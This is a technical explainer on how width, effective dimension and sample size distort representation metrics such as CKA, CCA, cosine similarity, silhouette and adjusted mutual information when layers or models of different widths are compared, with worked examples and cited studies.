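# Comparing representation metrics across layers and models of different width

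## What is being compared, and what makes two scores comparable

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. Researchers study what a network has learned by comparing these activations between two layers of one network, or two networks, and summarizing the comparison as a score. But layers differ in width, the number of units they have, and many common scores change with width even when nothing of interest has changed.

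Every such score is computed from a table of one layer's activations on n inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023) defines the layer's representation as this n × p matrix, where n is the sample size and p is the layer's width. With language models, a row often represents a single token (a word or a piece of one) or an average over the tokens of a text.

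Two representations of the same inputs have matching rows but not matching columns. Row 17 is the same image in both, but unit 17 of one network has no particular relation to unit 17 of the other, and the two networks may have different numbers of units.

### Where width comes from

For each image, a layer in a convolutional network outputs a stack of two-dimensional maps, one per channel. Researchers usually flatten the stack into one long row, so p is the number of channels times the number of positions in each map. A layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 columns. Later stages typically double the channels and halve the resolution in both directions, which gives 32,768 columns. Averaging over all positions near the output may leave 512, so p can vary 128-fold within one network. The first of these layers also has more columns than the CIFAR-10 image dataset has training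 images (50,000). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) notes that this occurs in real convolutional networks.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, behave differently. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and each block adds an update to it:

x_l = x_(l−1) + B_l(x_(l−1))

The sum requires both terms to have the same length, so the width normally stays constant across blocks. It differs between models because developers make larger models partly by widening them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) collects the published dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives those of a fully open family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*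 (2026) give the dimensions of some of the largest open models, as does *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) for Kimi K3.

| Model | Layers | Width of the residual stream or layer input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 24 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 24 | 2,048 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 32 | 2,560 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 28 | 1,536 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 36 | 2,560 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 36 | 4,096 |
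| K2-Horizon 32B | 64 | 5,120 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 48 | 2,560 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 61 | 6,144 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40 | 5,120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to width. In the K2-Horizon family, the 36B-A4B model has nearly ten times as many parameters as the 3.7B model but the same width. The larger model is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its weights for each token.

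A transformer can also have more than one width. Each block contains a feed-forward layer that is wider than the residual stream around it. In K2-Horizon 32B, the feed-forward layer has 26,624 units and the stream has 5,120. The DeepSeek-V4 models also have four parallel residual streams. In V4-Pro, these carry a total of 28,672 numbers per token between blocks, although each layer still takes an input of 7,168. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) describes GLM-5.3-Flash in the same way, with four streams of 4,096. Anyone comparing such models has to choose whether to record the combined streams or the layer input, and the choice changes p by a factor of four. Some experimental models also vary in width from block to block. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters whose blocks narrow to 30% of the usual width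 about three quarters of the way through the network.

### Similarity, clustering and probing

A similarity score takes two representations of the same inputs and returns one number, usually between 0 and 1. Among the common scores, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds linear combinations of units that correlate across the two representations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares their matrices of pairwise similarities between inputs. Neighbor overlap counts how many of an input's nearest neighbors are the same in both representations.

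A clustering score requires only one representation and a division of the inputs into groups. The groups may be known labels, such as the language of a sentence, or the output of a clustering algorithm. The score compares distances within groups to distances between groups. Researchers then compare scores across layers or models, for example to claim that layer 20 separates French from German more cleanly than layer 5.

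Probe accuracy also describes a single representation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, while the network stays frozen. High accuracy on new inputs is evidence that the layer encodes the property in a form the probe can use. A linear probe has one weight per unit for each class, so its number of weights grows with the layer's width.

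### Effective dimension

Width counts columns, and columns can be redundant. Copy every unit of a layer once and the width doubles, but the layer has gained nothing. A more informative count starts from the covariance matrix of the units. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_p are the variances of the representation along its principal directions, and the effective dimension is

(λ₁ + … + λ_p)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_p²)

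This quantity is also called the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) credits to Bell and Dean (1970). It equals p when all directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) explains a value in between as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum.

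A layer of 4,096 units might have ten directions that each hold 5% of the variance, with the other 4,086 splitting the remaining half evenly. The effective dimension is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the total variance. The ten large directions contribute 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 to that sum, and the others together contribute about 0.00006, so the small directions hardly affect the result. The effective dimension is 39.9, roughly a hundredth of the width.

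The tail of the spectrum holds half the variance, so it is debatable whether it should have so little effect on this measure. The entropy-based effective rank is more sensitive to the tail and comes to about 404 for the same layer, so the choice of measure alone changes the result by a factor of ten.

Real models show gaps of this size. Oskin trained transformers with a residual stream of 768 units and found an effective dimension of roughly ten in the middle of the network and seventy or more at the last layer. So a transformer's layers can differ in effective dimension, which matters to many scores, even though the residual stream has constant width. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that one unit in Llama-3.1 holds 32% of the variance of the residual stream. This alone caps the effective dimension at 1/0.32², or just under ten, regardless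 of the number of other units. The outlier occurs at tokens that carry content. It was absent at the token where the experimenters read off the model's decisions, but the effective dimension there was still only 10 to 14, depending on the inputs and on whether they first standardized the units.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports a very different result for the same model family. It puts the effective rank of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B at around 90% of its 4,096 dimensions, based on ten million activation vectors from a middle layer, with extreme-norm vectors excluded. These results can all be right because they differ in the measure, the token positions and the treatment of outliers. An effective dimension means little unless all three are stated. The effect of outliers ranges from very small to very large depending on the model. *Model Internal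 Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with huge activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in other models it took hundreds.

Larger models' representations do not reliably spread out more, either. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) divided the participation ratio by its largest possible value and compared eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The correlation between this normalized ratio and the logarithm of model size was −0.51, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only eight models.

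Small samples lower the measured dimension, substantially when the true dimension is high but only slightly when it is low. A covariance matrix from n inputs has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so a thousand inputs are too few to detect four thousand dimensions. For well-behaved data, the reciprocal of the measured dimension is close to 1/(true value) + 1/n. With 1,024 inputs, a 4,096-unit layer with equal variance in every direction would measure about 819, and the layer in the worked example would measure 38 instead of 40.

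A change in effective dimension can also move a score when the width stays the same. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an attempt to score the legibility of a 768-unit transformer, meaning how well the contents of its layers can be predicted. Training runs that failed to converge had effective dimensions of 30 to 46 over the first five layers, compared with 98 to 107 for the good runs. Every failed run scored as more legible than every good one (41 to 49% against 34 to 38%), because a layer with a collapsed effective dimension varies less and is therefore easier to predict.

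### What counts as the same representation

Before measuring how similar two representations are, one has to decide which differences to ignore. Researchers express this choice as invariance. A score is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either representation leaves the score unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations. Subtracting each column's mean, a routine first step, removes the effect of shifts, and most of the argument is about three of the remaining groups.

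An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the cloud of points, replacing X with XU where UᵀU = I. Reordering the units is a special case. The transformation preserves all distances and angles between inputs, so a score that is invariant to it treats two representations as the same when their points form the same shape at the same size. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by one positive constant. A score that is also invariant to scaling ignores differences in size.

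An invertible linear transformation replaces X with XA for any invertible matrix A, and it can stretch one direction a thousandfold while shrinking another. If a metric is invariant to these transformations, two representations count as the same when each is an exact linear function of the other. A reasonable argument for this invariance is that if a linear map follows the layer, multiplying its weights by the inverse of A undoes the change and leaves the network's output unchanged.

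Kornblith and colleagues nonetheless argue against invariance to invertible linear maps. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, so the variance of a direction carries information that a score with this invariance ignores. Variance also affects training, since gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first. The invariance also makes the score useless for wide representations. Once a representation has as many independent columns as rows, which requires p ≥ n, an invertible linear map can carry it to any other such representation, so the score must give all of them the same value.

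The choice of invariance also determines which notion of dimension matters. Rotation and uniform scaling do not change the effective dimension, but an invertible linear map can. In the worked example, rescaling every direction to equal variance raises the layer's effective dimension from 40 to 4,096. A score that is invariant to such maps therefore gives the thousands of low-variance directions the same weight as the ten high-variance ones. Scores that weight directions by variance, such as CKA, mostly reflect those ten.

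### When two scores are comparable

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they scale. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models score as more similar to vision models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models and found a correlation of 0.86 between CKA and the language model's capability.

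The larger models may have had more in common with the vision models, but their scores could also have been higher because they were wider and tended to have more layers. Widths in the study ranged from a fifth of the sample size to eight times it, and the sample of 1,024 images with their texts was small enough for width to matter. The protocol reports the best match over all pairs of layers, so a deeper model gets more chances at a high score. When Gröger and colleagues rescaled the scores against those from shuffled pairings, the correlation fell to 0.45. It stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap, so the trend was not entirely an artifact.

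To read a difference between two scores as a difference in content, one needs three things to be equal across the widths in question.

One factor in whether two scores are comparable is the chance level, the average score of two unrelated representations. If unrelated layers average 0.05 at one width and 0.30 at another, a rise from 0.20 to 0.40 between those widths mostly reflects the higher chance level.

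Two scores are also comparable only if the highest score each pair of layers could reach is the same. Linear regression, for example, measures how much of the variance in one representation a linear fit from the other explains. If a wide layer has 4,096 uncorrelated units of equal variance and a narrow layer is an exact copy of 1,024 of them, predicting the narrow layer from the wide one explains 100% of the variance, while predicting the wide layer from the narrow one explains 25%. That 25% is the most any 1,024-unit layer could explain, so it isn't comparable to a 25% from two layers of equal width, even though it is arguably an accurate measure of how much of the wide layer the narrow one captures.

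The last requirement is that the metric responds equally to equal amounts of shared signal. A metric can fail this requirement even when it meets the other two. Suppose two layers share 500 directions that carry half the variance of each, spread evenly, and the other half is independent noise spread evenly over the remaining directions. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA has a chance level of 0 and a ceiling of 1 at any width. But it gives 0.51 if both layers have 1,024 units and 0.88 if both have 4,096, even though the number of shared directions and their share of the variance are the same. The wider layers spread the noise over more directions, and CKA weights directions by their squared variance, so the noise lowers the score less. Subtracting the chance level cannot correct this, because the chance level is zero.

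## Distances and clustering scores as dimension grows

Clustering scores compare distances between inputs, so width affects the scores by changing those distances. In a wide layer whose units vary independently, all inputs are almost equally far from each other, which statisticians call distance concentration.

### Distance concentration

Suppose each of a layer's p units follows an independent standard Gaussian distribution. For two inputs, the difference on any one unit has variance 2, and the squared distance is the sum of p squared differences. Each squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8, so the sum has mean 2p and variance 8p. Its standard deviation as a fraction of its mean is

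√(8p) / 2p = √(2/p)

This relative spread is 0.125 at a width of 128 and 0.022 at a width of 4,096. The relative spread of the unsquared distance is about half as large, so in the wider layer 99% of pairs lie within 3% of the average distance.

In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a much more general result. They took a fixed number of data points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query point drawn independently of them. The distribution and the distance function may both change with the dimension. Suppose that the variance of the distance between the query point and a data point (or of some fixed power of that distance), divided by its squared mean, tends to zero as the dimension grows. Then for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest data point is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query point as the nearest tends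 to 1.

The theorem does not require independent coordinates, and it covers an example in which every coordinate correlates with every other. It also covers an example in which the variance of the i-th coordinate is 1/i. In a simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but four times as far in twenty dimensions.

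Other distance functions have the same problem. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, studied the L_q norms, which include Euclidean distance (q = 2) and Manhattan distance (q = 1, the sum of the absolute differences). They measured relative contrast, the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. For independent, uniformly distributed coordinates, relative contrast shrinks as 1/√p under every L_q norm, with a constant proportional to 1/√(2q + 1).

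Manhattan distance gives about 29% more contrast than Euclidean distance, the same gain as cutting the width by 40%. Powers below 1 give even more contrast. But of these norms, only Euclidean distance is invariant to rotation. A score based on Manhattan distance could differ between a representation and a rotated copy of it, which is a serious drawback when the gain is only a constant factor.

### Why trained networks keep some contrast

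A trained network has one fixed width, so a theorem about limits does not settle anything by itself. What matters is the relative spread at that width, and for Gaussian activations it is easy to compute. If the covariance has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_p, the squared distance has mean 2Σλ and variance 8Σλ², which makes the relative spread

√(2 / effective dimension)

In this formula, relative spread depends on a layer's effective dimension rather than its width. The layer from the earlier worked example, with 4,096 units and an effective dimension of 40, has a relative spread of 0.22, ten times that of a layer with 4,096 independent units of equal variance. In the transformer that Oskin measured, the formula gives 0.45 in the middle and at most 0.17 at the last layer, although both have the same width.

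This also makes the example with variances of 1/i look less alarming. Its effective dimension grows without limit, and the theorem applies, but the growth is only as the square of a logarithm. At 4,096 coordinates, the effective dimension is 48 and the relative spread is still 0.20.

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbour' Meaningful*, proved the converse of the 1999 theorem, that with a large enough sample, distances concentrate only if the relative variance tends to zero. They also showed that when each variable mixes a few hidden factors with independent noise, distances do not concentrate if the total contribution of the factors grows at least in proportion to the number of variables. For example, if every unit gets half its variance from one common Gaussian factor, the relative spread of the squared distance settles at 0.71 as the layer widens. Adding units that contain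 only noise makes distances concentrate again.

Class structure has a similar effect. Beyer and colleagues describe data that fall into tight clusters, with a query point that is certain to land in one of them. The members of that cluster are then clearly closer to the query than all other points are, at any dimension. Distances within the cluster may still be nearly equal, so identifying the query's cluster can be meaningful even when identifying its nearest neighbor is not.

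Contrast between distances is not necessarily useful, though. If one unit holds a third of the variance, as in Llama-3.1, it can account for much of the variation in distance even if it is unrelated to the property under study.

### Hubs

In high dimensions, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbors of many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbors of the other points. The average count is always k, but the distribution can be very lopsided, which they measured by its skewness (zero for a symmetric distribution). For 10,000 points with independent Gaussian coordinates and k = 5, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

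Hubs form because points near the center of the data tend to be closer to all other points. With p independent Gaussian units, a point whose squared distance from the center is one standard deviation below average has squared distances to other points that are smaller by about √(2p) on average. For a given query, the remaining variation between candidates has a standard deviation of about 2√p, so the central point's advantage is about 0.71 standard deviations at any width.

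In a wide layer, a point's nearest neighbors come from the extreme lower tail of the distances, where the shift in distance from being near the center makes a large difference. With 10,000 points and five neighbors each, this shift makes a central point more than ten times as likely to appear in a given point's neighbor list. In three dimensions, a point's neighbors depend mostly on its local surroundings, and being near the center makes a point only slightly more likely to appear in neighbor lists.

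This also fits an exception that Radovanović and colleagues found. Cosine distance, which ignores length, produced no such skew on Gaussian data centered at zero, where no direction is more central than another. They do not expect real data to behave this way. The L_0.5 distance, which uses one of the fractional powers that improve contrast, did produce hubs.

Across 50 real datasets, including text represented as word counts, the correlation between dimension and skewness was 0.62. But a speech dataset with 617 columns had a skewness of 1.1, lower than the 2.3 of an ozone dataset with 72 columns. Both have an estimated intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the data vary locally) of about 13. As with concentration, the number of columns predicts skewness poorly when the columns are redundant.

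Text retrieval has a version of this problem. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) discusses retrievability bias, in which a search system returns some documents far more readily than others, and notes that a document's retrievability varies between embedding models.

Hubs affect clustering because several popular algorithms start from lists of nearest neighbors. A hub that appears in the lists of points from two groups links those groups.

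### Cosine similarity and its baseline

Cosine similarity compares only direction, but it still depends on dimension. If the activations average zero and have similar lengths, the cosine between those for two unrelated inputs is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(effective dimension). That standard deviation is 0.016 for a layer of 4,096 independent units with equal variance and 0.16 for the layer in the worked example. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about 13 standard deviations above average in the first layer, but only about 1.3 in the second.

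Real activations seldom average zero. Researchers call a representation anisotropic when its activations favor some directions over others, and if the activations share a large mean, even unrelated inputs have a high cosine similarity. A single unit can cause this. Suppose one unit has a constant value of 32 and all the others vary independently around zero with variance 1. Two unrelated inputs then have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and about 0.2 at 4,096, because the constant makes up a smaller share of the squared length in the wider layer. Someone who compared raw cosines would conclude that inputs are more alike in the narrower model.

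If a dominant unit varies in sign and supplies 32% of the squared length of each of two activations, it adds 0.32 to their cosine similarity when its signs match and subtracts 0.32 when they differ. The outlier unit in Llama-3.1 could have an effect of this size, although its share may differ from token to token. In the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two dominant components can largely determine the cosine similarity.

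The usual correction is to measure the cosine of random pairs and rescale. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, did this for about 60 sentence encoders, most with embeddings of 384 to 1,024 units. They averaged the cosine over 250,000 pairs of unrelated sentences for each encoder and computed

(cosine − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

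After the correction, unrelated sentences score 0 on average and identical ones score 1. In the example with the constant unit, the corrected value exactly equals the cosine computed after subtracting the mean. The spread of scores for random pairs can still differ between models, so a corrected value of 0.2 can be rare in one model and common in another.

Even when scores are comparable, width alone may not explain the differences between them. Chiang and colleagues compared how encoders rate a sentence against its negation and against a version with one word replaced by a synonym. Among encoders trained on paraphrases, only a three-layer MiniLM model rated the negation as the closer match. They suspect that the model has too few parameters and too small an embedding. But three other MiniLM encoders trained on paraphrases also have 384-unit embeddings and did not rate the negation closer,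 so embedding width cannot be the whole explanation.

### Two clusters and the silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how well a given grouping fits the distances. For each input i, let a_i be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b_i its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is the average over all inputs of

(b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

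It ranges from −1 to 1. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and values near 0 mean that the clusters overlap.

Now take two Gaussian clusters of equal size whose centers are 4 apart, with independent noise of variance 1 on every unit. Two members of the same cluster are about √(2p) apart, and members of different clusters are about √(2p + 16) apart. The score is therefore close to

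1 − √(2p / (2p + 16))

which is 0.18 at p = 16 and 0.004 at p = 1,024. The clusters have not moved any closer together. A linear classifier that knows the direction between the centers can ignore all the others, and it classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly at either width.

The Davies–Bouldin index, another common score, also changes with dimension. For two clusters, it adds the average distance of each cluster's points from their center, then divides the sum by the distance between the two centers. With more clusters, it averages each cluster's largest ratio with any other cluster. Lower values are better. Here the index is about √p/2, which is 2 at p = 16 and 16 at p = 1,024.

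Both scores hold steady if the separation between clusters grows as √p, so that the clusters differ by one standard deviation along each of p suitably chosen axes.

| Width | Silhouette, centers 4 apart | Davies–Bouldin, centers 4 apart | Best linear accuracy, centers 4 apart | Silhouette, centers √p apart | Davies–Bouldin, centers √p apart | Best linear accuracy, centers √p apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
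| 16 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 97.7% | 0.18 | 2.0 | 97.7% |
| 128 | 0.030 | 5.7 | 97.7% | 0.18 | 2.0 | over 99.99% |
| 1,024 | 0.004 | 16 | 97.7% | 0.18 | 2.0 | over 99.99% |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 32 | 97.7% | 0.18 | 2.0 | over 99.99% |

In this example, the silhouette depends on width only through η, the share of the total variance that lies between the clusters, and the formula above becomes 1 − √((1 − η)/(1 + η)). A separation of 4 accounts for 20% of the variance at p = 16 but 0.4% at p = 1,024, so the silhouette collapses even though the clusters remain equally separable. When the separation is √p, the share is 20% at every width, and the silhouette stays the same while separability becomes essentially perfect as p grows.

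Copying every unit of a layer doubles its width and multiplies all distances by √2, but doesn't change the silhouette score. Adding units that carry no information about the labels lowers the score. A wide layer with many unrelated features should score low if the aim is to measure how much of the layer's variation the labels account for, but the low score is misleading if the aim is to find out whether the layer distinguishes the classes.

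Rottach and colleagues compared 27 text embedding models, with widths from 384 to 4,096, on 15 measures of their geometry, including the silhouette. They scaled every embedding to unit length and divided each measure by the largest absolute value observed. The division puts the measures on a common scale but doesn't change the ratio between two models' silhouettes. In the two-cluster example, the ratio of the silhouette at width 384 to the silhouette at width 4,096 would still be about ten to one.

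### Comparing found clusters with labels

One can also run a clustering algorithm and check whether its clusters match the labels, instead of scoring the labels against the distances. The final score then uses only the assignment of inputs to clusters, not the raw distances.

The simplest measure of a match is mutual information, the amount that knowing an input's cluster reveals about its label. It tends to rise with the number of clusters even if the assignment is random. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the amount expected by chance:

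AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy of the two groupings − expected MI)

A random assignment scores 0 on average and a perfect match scores 1. This correction for chance accounts for the number and sizes of the clusters, but not for how hard they are for the algorithm to find.

In the two-cluster example, that difficulty grows with the width p. A random member of the other cluster is closer to a given input than a random member of its own cluster about 18% of the time at p = 16 and 44% of the time at p = 1,024. A clustering algorithm can still succeed by pooling many inputs, but it needs more of them as p grows. By a standard result on large covariance matrices, the first principal component of this data begins to align with the direction separating the clusters only when the number of inputs exceeds about p/16. A study with 200 inputs therefore has enough at a width of 1,024, where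 the threshold is about 64, but not at 4,096, where it is about 256.

Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) tested this in practice in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*. They used two kinds of image encoder: ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 2,048 output units, and ViT-B, a transformer with 768. All the encoders were trained only on ImageNet-1k, some with its labels (supervised) and others with one of four self-supervised methods, which use only the images. They clustered the embeddings of 26 datasets with five algorithms, one of them in two versions. They tuned the algorithms on ImageNet training images and then kept the settings fixed.

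Lowe and colleagues hold the architecture, and therefore the width, fixed in their main comparisons. On average, self-supervised encoders scored 9.8 percentage points lower in AMI than a supervised encoder of the same architecture on images like those in ImageNet, and 4.1 points higher on datasets far from ImageNet, such as faces, textures and satellite images. Both averages exclude the masked autoencoder, whose encoders need further training before they are useful for whole images. Lowe and colleagues make no claim about which architecture is better, since the two also differ in capacity.

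The raw scores do not show a consistent effect of width. On nine broad ImageNet classes with supervised training, the wider ResNet-50 scored 69% and ViT-B scored 61%. With the self-supervised method DINO, ResNet-50 scored 70% and ViT-B scored 72%. The widths are the same in both comparisons, so something other than width must explain the reversal.

Width did affect the clustering step. Lowe and colleagues tried the embeddings at full width and after several kinds of reduction. UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep each point's nearest neighbors together, worked best for most trained encoders and algorithms. Any number of dimensions from 5 to 200 worked about equally well, and they used 50. Projection has problems of its own, but here it meant that most of the algorithms received the same number of dimensions from encoders of 768 and 2,048 units.

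One of the algorithms merges points into clusters until the distances between clusters exceed a threshold. So that one threshold could work for embeddings of different dimensions, Lowe and colleagues divided Euclidean distances by the square root of the dimension. This cancels the growth in the average distance but doesn't prevent distances from concentrating around that average. After linear reduction by principal components, the algorithm performed well at only about two neighboring thresholds of the 21 tested, while after UMAP it performed well over a broad range. A narrow range is expected when distances are nearly equal, because a small change in the threshold then changes the result from many tiny clusters to a single large one.

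The number of clusters also varied widely when this algorithm set it. On photographs of house numbers, with ten digits as labels, it found 79 clusters in one ResNet-50 encoder and 4,729 in the ViT-B encoder trained by the same method. Without a correction for chance, the ViT-B encoder would have had a large, unfair advantage.

Lowe and colleagues also report that the silhouette of the clusters they found correlates strongly with AMI, especially when they compute it after UMAP, and they suggest using it in place of AMI when no labels exist. But they pooled all datasets and encoders to measure this correlation. Some datasets are easy for every encoder and others are hard for all of them, which could produce a strong correlation even if the silhouette were poor at ranking encoders on any one dataset. The correlation also did not hold for untrained networks.

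### Which comparisons across widths are defensible

The safest comparison is between the gap separating two training methods at one width and the gap separating the same methods at another. Anything that width adds equally to both methods cancels out. Lowe and colleagues' results allow this comparison for the methods they tested on both architectures. It still assumes that a ten-point gap means the same at both widths, which becomes doubtful when scores are close to 0 or 100%.

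A direct comparison of AMI between two models of different width should use the same inputs, clustering algorithm and number of clusters, with both representations reduced to the same dimension. Each model also needs an untrained network of its own architecture as a baseline. Lowe and colleagues call the performance of raw pixels and untrained networks negligible, which is true for most of their datasets but not all. On MNIST's handwritten digits, raw pixels averaged 54% and an untrained ResNet-50 averaged 37%, compared with 71% for a supervised ResNet-50.

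The untrained baselines also differ between architectures, and neither architecture is consistently higher. With the density-based algorithm HDBSCAN, the untrained ResNet-50 scored 36% on MNIST and the untrained ViT-B scored 15%, but on satellite images ViT-B scored 26% and ResNet-50 scored 17%. A single baseline for both models would therefore have favored one or the other depending on the dataset.

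Silhouettes can be compared across widths as a measure of the share of variance the labels account for, but reporting that share next to the silhouette is clearer. The same applies to layers of one transformer, which have the same width but different effective dimensions. If the labels account for 20% of a layer's variance and an unrelated outlier unit then grows until it holds 32% of the total, the silhouette falls from 0.18 to roughly 0.13 with no change in the classes. Computing the score with and without the highest-variance units shows how much of the difference between layers comes from those units.

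Shuffling the labels gives a baseline for testing whether the classes are separated at all, and even a tiny score can be strong evidence that they are. With 1,000 inputs, the silhouette of 0.004 at p = 1,024 is nearly 90 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. The silhouette of 0.18 at p = 16 is about 400 above, so the number of standard deviations is no more comparable across widths than the silhouette itself. Subtracting the shuffled scores changes almost nothing, because they average close to zero at both widths. Training a classifier on each representation is a more direct test of whether one model separates the classes better than a wider one, though the classifier's accuracy also depends on width, in a different way.

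## Canonical correlation and the ratio of width to sample size

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how closely weighted sums of one layer's units can match weighted sums of another's, without using distances between inputs. A wide layer has many weights to adjust, so with too few inputs even unrelated layers match well.

### From two layers to a list of correlations

Let X and Y be representations of the same n inputs, with widths p₁ ≤ p₂ and each column's mean subtracted. Each column then has n entries that sum to zero, so it lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The weighted sums of X's columns form a subspace called the column space of X. Its dimension is p₁ if no column is redundant, which requires p₁ ≤ n − 1.

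Let Q_X be a matrix whose columns span the same subspace as X's columns but are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and let Q_Y be the same for Y. The singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y are the canonical correlations ρ₁, …, ρ_p₁, all between 0 and 1. The first is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of X's units and any weighted sum of Y's. Each later correlation is the highest among weighted sums uncorrelated with the earlier sums.

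Two averages are in common use:

mean correlation = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁) / p₁

mean squared correlation = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p₁²) / p₁

Both depend only on the two column spaces, so duplicating every unit in a layer leaves them unchanged. In the rest of the argument, "width" therefore strictly means the number of linearly independent columns.

Width affects the mean squared correlation even with unlimited inputs, because the mean weights every direction equally. In the earlier example of two layers that share 500 directions and otherwise contain independent noise, it falls from 500/1,024 = 0.49 at a width of 1,024 to 500/4,096 = 0.12 at a width of 4,096, while CKA rises from 0.51 to 0.88.

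### The chance level

Suppose Y is independent of X, and its rows are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. Kornblith and colleagues note that the mean squared correlation equals the share of variance explained when one predicts the columns of Q_X from Y by linear regression. For a single column, that share is the squared length of its projection onto Y's column space. This column space is a p₂-dimensional subspace pointing in a random direction within n − 1 dimensions, so on average it captures p₂ of the n − 1 equal shares of any fixed column's squared length. The chance level of the mean squared correlation is therefore

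p₂ / (n − 1)

as long as p₂ is at most n − 1. The width of the narrower layer does not appear. With 1,024 inputs, a 768-unit layer has a chance level of 0.75 against another 768-unit layer and also against a 10-unit layer.

The chance level of the canonical correlations does not depend on effective dimension either. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, prove that for independent Gaussian data the distribution of the canonical correlations is the same whatever the covariance within each layer. So the 4,096-unit layer with an effective dimension of 40 has the same chance level as 4,096 independent units of equal variance. Distances, by contrast, depend on effective dimension and hardly at all on the number of columns.

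Individual correlations also vary widely around the average. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated two unrelated datasets with 100 and 150 variables and 500 samples. The true correlations are all zero, but in the limit law for this case the squared sample correlations range from 0.01 to 0.75, so the largest correlation is about 0.86. They warn that high canonical correlations in high-dimensional data do not show that two datasets are related.

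For two unrelated layers of equal width and 1,024 inputs, the same theory gives these approximate values:

| Width of both layers | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation | Correlations equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| 768 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1 | 513 |
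| 1,023 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | all |

For unrelated layers of equal width, the mean correlation is about 0.85 × √(p/n) when the ratio of width p to sample size n is small. Keeping it below 0.05 takes about 288 inputs per unit, or 1.2 million inputs at a width of 4,096. Keeping the mean squared correlation below 0.05 takes far less data, about 20 inputs per unit, or 82,000 at the same width.

Real activations are not Gaussian, but this is probably not a serious problem. Yang (2020), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proved that the limiting distribution of the largest correlation also holds for linear mixtures of independent non-Gaussian variables, if extreme values are rare enough. Dependence between rows is more serious. If the inputs are consecutive tokens of a text and both layers change slowly from one token to the next, the data act like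 a smaller sample, and the chance level is higher than the formula gives.

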